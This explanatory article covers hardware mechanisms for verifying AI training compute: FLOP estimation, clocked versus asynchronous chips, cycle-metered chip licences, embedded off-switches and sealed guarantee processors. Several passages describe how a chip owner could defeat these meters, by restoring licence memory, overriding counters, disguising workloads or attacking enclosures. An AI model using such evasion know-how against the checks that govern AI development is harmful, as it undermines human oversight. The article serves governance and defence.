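# Verifying AI training compute in hardware: how a chip's timing and design affect monitoring

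## How training compute is counted and how chips keep time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest language models of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some laws impose duties for models whose training compute exceeds a set total, and several researchers have proposed that the chips themselves should measure the total or prove it to an outsider. How well a chip could do that depends partly on the kind of arithmetic it performs and how its circuits keep time.

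### Why compute stands in for capability

Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do after training. Training compute is the best predictor so far, because a language model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers used this relationship to plan their model. They trained small models on compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted curves, known as scaling laws, to the results. They then used the curves to choose the large model's size and forecast its score on a test of science questions. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low.

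In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add practical reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, and it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly applies to the richest developers. They acknowledge that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly a fifth of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), and this produced a disproportionate gain in reasoning. Models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which no training total includes. The study therefore recommends using compute thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and advises against using them to track a fixed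 level of capability.

### Two estimates, and one run worked both ways

One estimate starts from the model. In a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). Each parameter multiplies one value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts them as two FLOP even where a chip fuses them into one instruction. A pass through a model with N parameters thus costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, since the chip must compute one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the values that travel between layers. The sum is 6N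 per token, and for D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula leaves out the compute used for attention, the step that compares the tokens of a text with one another. This compute grows with the length of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

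training compute = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The peak rate depends on the number format. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in an 8-bit format.

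Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to do both calculations. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the second, Meta reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives sustained rates of 380 to 430 TFLOP/s per chip, a utilisation of 38 to 43%. Multiplying the chip-seconds by 400 TFLOP/s gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17% more than the first result.

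Erben and colleagues made a more detailed count that includes attention and got 4.06 × 10²⁵, which closes somewhat less than half of the gap. The rest may come from later stages of training that the token count omits, or from an average rate a little under 400. Hardware faults explain little of it, since Erben and colleagues estimate that they reduced utilisation in this run by about 1%. A gap of this size is ordinary, as the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published detail.

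The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both can rest on the same operation count. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for this model calculate utilisation by dividing the model's own operation count by the time per training step, the number of chips and their peak rate. If the second estimate uses the developer's utilisation figure, it therefore reuses the first, and comparing them mostly checks that the chip-hours are consistent with the number of tokens. Without that figure, 30.84 million H100-hours show only that the run used at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16. Erben and colleagues cite a usual utilisation range of 20 to 60% for language models, which would put the run between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate also varies with the task. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that the same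 model, on Nvidia hardware, ran at 1,258 TFLOP/s per chip on texts of 8,000 tokens and 883 TFLOP/s on texts of a million.

Epoch AI prefers the count from the model wherever the details are public, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues would have developers report both figures, but for regulation they lean towards the hardware count, for reasons that seem good. Developers guard the parameter count and dataset size more closely than their chip-hours, and the hardware count includes work that a simple formula misses. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained on games against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the work. However, chip-hours don't distinguish between kinds of work, which makes a rule that exempts some technique hard to apply.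 The European Commission (2025) accepts both kinds of estimate in its guidelines.

Outsiders usually have to estimate a closed model's training compute from its hardware alone. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. Assuming each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total would be 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This range understates the uncertainty. When an estimate rests mainly on plausible values for unreported hardware and training time, Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction.

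### Measuring, reporting and verifying

A developer can measure its training compute with either formula and report the result to a regulator, but the regulator has no particular reason to believe the number. Verification means that a second party checks the claim against evidence that the developer could not easily fake. Cryptographers call the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier.

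Current rules mostly just require developers to report their training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A prover can understate a declared run or leave a run out altogether. A flawless meter on every registered chip would expose the understatement, but it would not detect a run on chips unknown to the verifier.

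How strong the evidence must be depends on the prover. A cooperative prover wants the verifier to get the right number, so the errors to look for are honest mistakes. An adversarial prover wants a false number to pass, and may rewrite the chip's software, disguise the work or open the chip's package and attack the circuits. The same tool can perform very differently in the two settings. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training in cooperative data centres with 95% accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on workloads disguised as something else.

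O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want such mechanisms to withstand skilled attackers, potentially including states. Ansari sets the easier standard that tampering should leave traces an inspector can find, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, even if a state could eventually break the hardware.

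Many of these proposals rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or measurements. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts, a routine called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the chip's lowest layer of software, before running it, and the chip stores a digital fingerprint of what it loaded. The verifier later sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprint and the measurement it is reporting, and the verifier checks the signature. Because the random number is new each time, the prover cannot reuse an old answer.

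A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the operating system can neither read nor change. Measurement software can run there on the prover's own computer. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms might work on existing chips, with only firmware or driver updates to use these features.

Attestation ties a number to a particular chip running particular software. It does not guarantee that the number measures the right thing. For example, signing a count of clock ticks does not make it a measure of computation. Attestation also fails if an attacker extracts the signing key.

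### Circuits with and without a clock

A digital chip consists largely of logic, which calculates, and registers, which hold values between calculations. When the inputs to a piece of logic change, the effects spread through it at uneven speeds, so its output may briefly take wrong values before it settles. The circuit therefore needs a way to determine when the output is ready.

A synchronous chip keeps time with a clock, a signal that rises and falls at a steady pace, often more than a billion times a second. In a two-stage pipeline that multiplies and then adds, the multiplier's register takes in a pair of numbers on the first tick. On the second tick, the adder's register takes in the product, and the multiplier's register takes in a new pair. The first sum is ready on the third tick, and the pipeline delivers another result on every tick after that.

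Suppose the multiplication can take up to 0.5 billionths of a second and the addition 0.2. Each clock interval must be long enough for the multiplication, so the clock can tick at most two billion times a second, and the adder is idle for more than half of each interval. *Asynchronous Design Shows Promise* (Song, *Microprocessor Report*, 1997) explains that the clock period must exceed the longest delay anywhere in the circuit, even if that delay seldom occurs.

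A chip has a definite peak rate because its clock ticks steadily. A chip with 250,000 of these pipelines can perform 500,000 FLOP per tick, so at two billion ticks a second its peak is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100. But the clock can keep ticking when the pipelines have no useful work, so the number of ticks shows only how much arithmetic the chip could have done. The hardware formula needs its utilisation term to calculate how much it actually did.

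An asynchronous chip has no global clock, so neighbouring circuits signal each other when data is ready. In a pipeline where a multiplier feeds an adder, the multiplier puts its product on the wires and then flips a request wire. The adder's register locks in the product and flips an acknowledge wire. The multiplier must wait for this acknowledgement before replacing the product with the next one. Meanwhile, the adder calculates its sum and sends a request to the next circuit. The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland presented this scheme, called the micropipeline, in a 1989 lecture.

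The multiplier still needs a way to signal that it has finished. The easy solution is to send the request through a chain of gates that is slower than the slowest multiplication, but then every stage again runs at its own worst case. A circuit that detects completion avoids this but is harder to build. Song describes one in the SPARC64, a processor from Hal Computer. Its clockless divider needed 5 to 8 cycles of the surrounding clock, where a conventional design would have needed 54, but it took up two and a half times the area. The rest of the SPARC64 was clocked, so a chip can combine the two kinds of circuit.

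An asynchronous chip has no global clock cycles to count, and its speed can vary with the data, the temperature and the supply voltage, so manufacturers cannot derive the peak rate on its data sheet from a clock frequency. But a designer could count requests instead, and because requests occur only when there is something to process, they may track the real work more closely than clock ticks do. Asynchronous chips are also harder to inspect. Engineers can freeze a clocked chip, read out its entire state and advance it by one tick, whereas Song notes that an asynchronous chip either runs at full speed or is stopped.

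### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is modeled on nervous systems. It usually places memory beside the computing circuits, whereas a conventional computer keeps them apart. Its activity is often driven by spikes, the brief, discrete events through which the units of a spiking neural network, called neurons, communicate. Each neuron keeps a running value, which an incoming spike raises or lowers according to the strength of the connection. In common designs, the value also decays over time. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike. A common unit of work on these chips is the synaptic operation, which is the update that one spike causes through one connection.

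A silent neuron sends nothing, so the amount of work depends on the data. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that the energy advantage of neuromorphic systems shrinks as spikes become more frequent. The simple formula for training compute also fails, because two examples of equal length can trigger very different numbers of synaptic operations. Nor can the work be converted to FLOP at a single rate. *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (Szczerek and Podobas, 2025) estimates that advancing one neuron by a millisecond takes about 5 FLOP in the simplest common neuron model and about 1,200 in the most detailed.

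Szczerek and Podobas require only that a neuromorphic system compute with neurons and synapses and communicate by spikes. They therefore count synchronous digital machines as neuromorphic in their survey, though people often assume that neuromorphic chips must be asynchronous. An older definition they discuss did require event-driven operation, with neurons that update independently of one another. Other writers use the word more loosely, for chips that borrow the brain's layout but have no spikes.

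Clockless, or asynchronous, chips can be neuromorphic (modeled on the brain), but they don't have to be. Intel's Loihi 2 is both asynchronous and neuromorphic. Amulet2e, which a team at the University of Manchester built in the 1990s, ran ordinary ARM processor instructions without a clock.

### Other things called asynchronous

Engineers who train models on clocked chips also use the word "asynchronous", but often to mean that tasks overlap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes asynchronous communication between GPUs, in which a chip starts sending its results to a neighbour and carries on calculating before the transfer is complete. The Nvidia system in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* goes further by scheduling transfers separately for each matrix multiplication, so that chips calculate during much of the time they would otherwise spend waiting.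 It reached 1,060 TFLOP/s per chip across 12,288 chips. Google overlapped larger pieces of work in a benchmark of November 2026, in which some chips generated code while others learned from it, and the training chips waited less than 3% of the time. This kind of overlap raises utilisation and shortens the run, but the clock speed stays the same and a given model and dataset still need about as many operations. A verifier who used an outdated utilisation figure would therefore underestimate the total number of operations.

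The word can also describe the timing of a whole training run. Most of Llama 3's training ran on parallel groups of GPUs, each with its own share of the data, that synchronised after every training step. In looser schemes, groups of machines train their own copies of a model for many steps between merges, so they can be far apart and use slow connections. Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to compute governance and reports that workload classifiers lose accuracy when a run spans several cloud providers. Distributing a run doesn't make each chip's share of the compute harder to count, but the verifier has difficulty finding all the chips and establishing that they worked on the same model.

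Of clockless operation, overlapping tasks and infrequent synchronisation, only clockless operation is a property of the circuit. An ordinary GPU has a clock, but it can still overlap its tasks and take part in a training run that seldom synchronises.

The chips that train frontier models in late 2026 are all clocked. OpenAI used Nvidia GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Google also trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and mentions neuromorphic designs only among those still in development.

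## Usage licences measured in clock cycles

Because the chips that train frontier models all have clocks, a regulator could ration their use in clock cycles. Offline licensing would do this by letting an AI chip run only while it had a valid digital licence, which the chip could check itself without an internet connection. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed the idea in January 2024. So did *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Both proposals were meant first for export control, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a minimal version that manufacturers might be able to add, through a firmware update, to chips they had already sold.

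### How the licence works

A licence in this design is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles, the ID of the one chip it is for, and its own ID. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so if an owner swapped in a different key, the firmware would fail the signature check at secure boot.

Suppose a chip has used up licence 4. Its firmware looks in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and finds licence 5. The firmware checks that the licence's device ID matches the chip, that 5 is higher than any licence ID the chip has used, that the number of cycles is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It then records licence 5 as used, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip run normally. The meter counts down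 as the clock ticks, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for licence 6. If there isn't one, the chip reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.

The device ID prevents one licence from running thousands of chips, and the licence ID prevents it from running a single chip indefinitely. Because licence IDs always rise, the chip has to store only the highest one used. But an owner who can write to that memory could copy its contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. Petrie therefore suggests recording licences in eFuses, which a chip can burn once and never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse and the chip had 100, each licence would have to cover about 18 days for the chip to last five years. Long licences are poorly suited to emergencies, because a regulator that stops issuing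 them must wait for the current ones to run out.

Owners could also save up licences for such an emergency. To prevent this, the regulator could require chips to attest that they have used their old licences before it issues more. A chip loses any unused balance on its licence when it powers down. Preserving that balance would require memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner cannot.

The firmware also needs rollback protection, which stops an owner from loading an older, properly signed version that has no licence check. Nvidia's documents list this feature and secure boot for the H100, so Petrie thinks the chip could probably support the design. It is unclear, though, how much free secure memory the chip has. Someone with the right equipment could still attack the circuits, but Petrie accepts that risk because an evader would have to repeat the attack on thousands of chips.

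### Why cycles

Petrie gives four reasons for metering clock cycles. Clock cycles are the closest proxy for the time a chip has been in use, which is simple to regulate. The aim is to switch chips on or off, so the design does not need a finer measure. All AI chips can track clock cycles. AI chips probably also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering.

Clock cycles are a cruder measure of computation than arithmetic operations, but they may be better for a licence meant to switch chips off. An allowance in cycles runs down even while a chip waits for work, so the regulator knows roughly when it will end. An allowance in operations would not shrink on an idle chip, so an owner could keep it in reserve for months.

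The premise that all AI chips can count cycles holds for the GPUs and TPUs that train today's frontier models, but it fails for an asynchronous chip like Loihi 2, which would need a meter for some other event. A check that required a fixed ratio between two clocks would also raise false alarms, because chips change their clock speeds in normal use.

O'Gara and colleagues summarise Petrie's argument by describing clock cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. This goes further than Petrie does, since none of the four reasons is that cycles measure computation. A worked example shows that the proxy is loose.

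### What 10¹⁵ cycles would permit

Petrie's sample licence is for 10¹⁵ cycles. To convert this into time and FLOP on an H100, one needs the chip's clock speed and its peak rate. Nvidia's product table has no clock speed, and its rate for 16-bit arithmetic, 1,979 TFLOP/s, relies on a feature called sparsity, which doubles throughput for networks with a suitable pattern of zeros. The dense rate, without that feature, is half as high, at 989 TFLOP/s. The server version of the chip has 132 processor blocks, according to Nvidia's description of the architecture, and each block can perform 4,096 dense 16-bit FLOP per tick. The clock speed behind the advertised rate is therefore:

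989 × 10¹² ÷ (132 × 4,096) ≈ 1.83 × 10⁹ ticks per second, or 1.83 GHz

At that speed the licence lasts 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.83 × 10⁹) ≈ 546,000 seconds, or about 6.3 days. If every block worked on every clock cycle, the chip would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁰ dense 16-bit FLOP in that time.

A real training run achieves less. At 40% utilisation, one licence yields about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 463,000 licences. On 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days and use 4.6 licences per chip. Because each licence works on only one chip, every chip would need five licences, and the regulator would have to issue 500,000.

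To guarantee that no run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator has to assume 100% utilisation, which allows only 185,000 licences per run. If it assumed 40%, a more efficient developer could exceed the limit. Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 203,000 licences at 1.83 GHz. The regulator would have blocked this run even though it used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the limit.

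Because idle cycles count too, the licence sets only a ceiling on the work, and that ceiling depends on the number format. An H100 does twice as many operations per tick with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same licence permits 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 8-bit, and the regulator in the example would have to halve its allocation again. The chip does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on 16,896 cores, separate from its matrix-multiplication units. Together these cores perform at most 33,792 FLOP per tick, or 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per licence. The two ceilings differ by a factor of about 30, and the cycle count doesn't show which format the chip used.

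The amount of work done per cycle also differs between chip generations. The H100 has 132 processor blocks where its predecessor, the A100, had 108, and each H100 block does twice as much 16-bit matrix arithmetic per cycle. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles therefore permits about 2.4 times as much of this work on an H100 as on an A100. This problem is the easiest to fix, because the licence names a particular chip and a regulator that knows the model can adjust the number of cycles.

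The licence allows the same maximum number of operations at any clock speed, because that maximum depends on the number of ticks and the work per tick. Clock speed changes only how long the licence lasts in calendar time, which was the quantity Petrie wanted to approximate. An H100's clock can be locked at 1.98 GHz (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*), and the licence would then run out in 5.8 days. Google Cloud warns that the clock may slow down when a GPU overheats, which would make the licence last longer.

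A cycle licence gives a verifier something like cryptographically signed chip-hours, but the verifier still has to get utilisation and number format from elsewhere. The licence also doesn't identify the model. A developer might use 463,000 licences on a single large training run, on dozens of small ones, or on answering users' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses licensing to obtain some of the missing information. Chips would periodically submit certificates about their activity, and would lose some of their functions if they didn't receive confirmation of receipt in time. If the verifier also knew how many chips the prover had and their computing capacity, the prover could account for all of that capacity only by disclosing every certificate. The licence then enforces reporting, while whatever mechanism produces the certificates has to measure the activity.

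### Other things a chip could meter

Later proposals have moved towards counting operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests licences for a fixed amount of either FLOP or clock time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a budget in FLOP. It cites Petrie's 2024 paper for the enforcement mechanism, but Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, so it would have to be replaced.

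Kulp and colleagues at RAND had already listed several candidates, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce. The table compares them as measures of training compute.

| Meter | What it records | How it can mislead | Needs a global clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Ticks while the chip is on | Idle and busy ticks look the same | Yes |
| Arithmetic-unit use | Floating-point or integer operations | A meter on one kind of unit misses work on the other | No |
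| Memory traffic | Movement of weights, intermediate values and training data | The same arithmetic can need much or little traffic | No |
| Interconnect traffic | Data exchanged with other chips | Runs that seldom synchronise exchange little | No |
| Energy | Total electricity consumed | Energy per operation varies with the format and the chip | No |
| Elapsed time | Time since the licence began | Idle and busy time look the same | No, but it needs a trusted timekeeper |

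Arithmetic-unit use comes closest to the legal quantity, but a meter would have to cover both floating-point and integer units. Nvidia rates the H100 at the same speed for 8-bit integers as for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a developer who could move most of a run into integer arithmetic would use little of a budget that counted only floating-point operations. The meter would also have to record the format of each operation if the rules treated formats differently.

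Memory and interconnect traffic are more useful as clues to the kind of work being done. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that they are working on one large model, which cycle and FLOP counts cannot show. Energy use is the hardest of these measures to fake completely, since everything a chip does takes electricity. But it also depends on factors unrelated to the number of operations, such as temperature and how far the data travels.

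### The counters already in GPUs

GPUs already record most of these quantities. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, lists counters on the H100 for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over its links to other GPUs and to the host computer. In the interface Wassermann and colleagues describe, a program takes a sample before and after a piece of work, and the software calculates the metrics from the two samples. They also took readings from a cluster of 208 H100s once a minute for four weeks, and derived each chip's power draw from a counter that adds up its energy use. Operators of large clusters similarly use arithmetic counters to estimate utilisation and sometimes to catch mistakes in the operation counts that training software reports.

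Turning these counters into a licence meter would mainly require extra logic that stops the chip at a maximum value. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the weakest against an adversary. Manufacturers built the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. Nobody needed to protect the readings from the chip's owner, because engineers have no reason to falsify them when speeding up a program, but under a licence the owner would be the most likely attacker.

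Existing security features don't close this gap because they mostly protect one cloud customer from another, or a customer's data from the operator. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these features typically aren't meant to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Signing a counter's reading wouldn't help if the owner had already cut or overridden the wire that feeds the counter.

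Several meters on one chip make that attack harder, because the attacker has to keep all their readings consistent. However, one meter can catch only some false readings in another. If the arithmetic counter shows 5.4 × 10²⁰ dense 16-bit FLOP, an H100's clock must have ticked at least 10¹⁵ times, so a cycle meter that shows half as many is broken or has been altered. But the cycle meter can't reveal that an owner has disabled the arithmetic counter, because an idle chip would also show 10¹⁵ cycles with almost no arithmetic.

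An energy meter could help there. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so a chip running at full load for 6.3 days would use about 106 kilowatt-hours. A chip that used nearly that much but reported hardly any operations would be worth inspecting. Legitimate workloads can also move a lot of data while doing little arithmetic, so the check has to allow a margin, and a careful cheat could hide a modest undercount within it.

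Petrie argues that a failed consistency check must have a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the licence, because otherwise attackers could keep trying. This makes false alarms more harmful. O'Gara and colleagues warn that in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a small rate of false alerts can disrupt training.

### Thousands of small meters

A single meter and a single halting mechanism give an attacker two obvious targets. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading both functions across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as a circuit that performs certain additions or one that sends packets of data left or right according to their address. If an attacker disables a few blocks, the rest still stop the chip. To use the chip without a licence, the attacker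 would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control.

Each block has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the regulator or another authoriser. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation the block authorises lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its piece of logic. An old licence is useless because it matches an old random number, so the main version of the design needs no record of past licences.

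Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add defences against attackers who disrupt the voltage or read secrets from a chip's power use. The main version stores only a public key, so the concern about secrets applies mostly to variants that store a key or other secret shared with the authoriser. Even at three times the size, the blocks would use about 1.5% of the chip's transistors. A bigger problem is that a manufacturer would have to show that every useful path through the chip passes through several blocks. Otherwise, owners could write programs that avoid them.

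An operation in Petrie's design is whatever the block controls, so Ansari goes beyond what Petrie specifies by listing the design among mechanisms that count FLOP. A block that performs additions would count some of the chip's arithmetic, but one that routes packets would count packets, and the number of packets per FLOP depends on the program. Adding up the allowances used by thousands of blocks would not give training compute. The blocks limit use, and Petrie leaves to future work the idea of having them also sign a log of what they allowed.

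The 2025 off-switch depends less on a clock than the 2024 firmware design does. In the 2024 design, the signature check, the licence IDs and the halt are ordinary logic and memory, which engineers could build without a global clock, but the meter and the comparison between clocks both need one. In the 2025 design, the allowance falls when an operation occurs, whether or not a clock times the operations. The random numbers come from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips at slightly irregular intervals without an outside clock. The circuit that checks signatures would normally have a clock, but a local one would be enough.

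Petrie had clocked accelerators in mind and suggests placing the blocks where a pipeline has spare time in each clock cycle. On an asynchronous chip, a block might halt its neighbours by withholding its acknowledgements. The same property that makes the design portable also means that an idle chip does not use up its allowance while the power stays on, a weakness of any off-switch based on counting operations.

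### How close these designs are to use

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. The estimates were rough because the details of the chips are not public. Petrie reasoned that Nvidia had already shipped a harder feature in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some gaming GPUs. That feature had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a cycle meter does not need to identify the workload.

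Ansari, writing in April 2026, is less optimistic. On a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", on-chip compute metering, embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licences all fall on the third step, "requires R&D", for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Petrie's estimate is for a version that physical attacks could defeat. CNAS estimated that mechanisms able to withstand an adversary with physical access to the chip would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years of work, and Ansari reports that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

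Ansari recommends choosing the metering method according to who must prove compliance. Adapted performance counters could serve domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, while international verification would rely on a guarantee processor, a second processor in a sealed enclosure that counts operations. RAND's version of offline licensing would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, rather than stopping it. Owners might accept this more easily, but 100,000 expired chips would still have the combined peak rate of 1,000 licensed ones.

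The licence itself is the most mature part of the scheme. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, which shows that signed files can control, on a commercial scale, what chips do. However, Intel's customers can decline to buy the extra functions, so the product has never had to withstand tampering by owners with as much to gain as a developer hiding a frontier training run.

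## FlexHEG: a second processor that counts operations

A cycle licence does not count arithmetic operations. The AI chip has counters that do, but the chip's owner may want to falsify them. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would instead count operations with a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip and outside the owner's control. This processor would also track results as they move between chips, so it could report a total for a model as well as for each chip.

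David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept, in which each device would enforce agreed rules by itself and report to nobody. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for prototypes. The same month, Petrie, who also proposed the cycle licence, sketched a design with Aarne and colleagues in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concluded that early versions probably couldn't enforce rules this way, partly because a chip cannot detect malicious intent and partly because new hardware would need inspections before anyone trusted it. The paper therefore gave more attention to devices that only verify their owners' claims, and suggested starting with the number of FLOP used to train a model.

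### What goes inside the enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with its own clock, random number generator and signing key. Its design would be published so that rival states could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Changes to its rules would need signatures from several parties, for example five of seven governments.

The interlock is the component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can use it to read, block or encrypt this traffic, which includes training data, model weights, results for other chips, and kernels (the small programs that the host computer sends to the accelerator).

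The interlock cannot record operations that start and end inside the accelerator. It can record that two matrices went in and one came out, but not how many multiplications took place in between. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if the accelerator is too secret or complicated to check, the second processor can rely only on the traffic and on its own clock cycles. The second processor could also read the accelerator's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a sophisticated attacker might fake the responses, because they travel through several other components.

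How much of the computation stays hidden depends on where the interlock sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with nearby GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink, and 128 over the PCIe link to the wider network. An interlock beside the memory could monitor far more of the computation than one on the PCIe link, but it would have to keep up with about 23 times the traffic.

Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the card that connects accelerators to the wider network, because data-centre operators can replace it without changing the AI chip. However, the card does not carry NVLink traffic, so the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 system can exchange data without using it. An interlock on the card would have to treat all 72 GPUs as a single accelerator, or it would miss most of the communication between them.

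The enclosure protects all of this from physical attack. It can be tamper-evident, leaving traces for an inspector to find, or tamper-responding, reacting as soon as it detects an attack. A typical tamper-responding design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a battery-powered sensor then erases the signing key. The sensor could also permanently disable the accelerator by burning many tiny fuses throughout it.

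IBM and a company called Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, but these are for cryptographic processors, which give off much less heat than AI chips. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. According to a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, attackers with enough time can image or modify a chip and extract its secrets.

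### Counting across many chips

A total for each chip would leave room for false accounts of what the chips were doing. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre is answering users' questions when all of it is training one model. The developer might also describe one long training run as several unrelated ones. Their counting scheme is meant to prevent this by attaching a history to the data:

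1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again. It must stay off long enough for its memory to fade, because results left over from an earlier job would otherwise enter the new one uncounted.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data as a prefix. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
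4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

The table follows three accelerators, with very small numbers.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Log at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A 2,000 | B 0 | C 0 |
| A sends its result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000; B 0 | A 2,000; C 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP and C performs 500 | A 2,000 | A 2,000; B 1,000 | A 2,000; C 500 |
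| B sends its result to C | A 2,000 | A 2,000; B 1,000 | A 2,000; B 1,000; C 500 |
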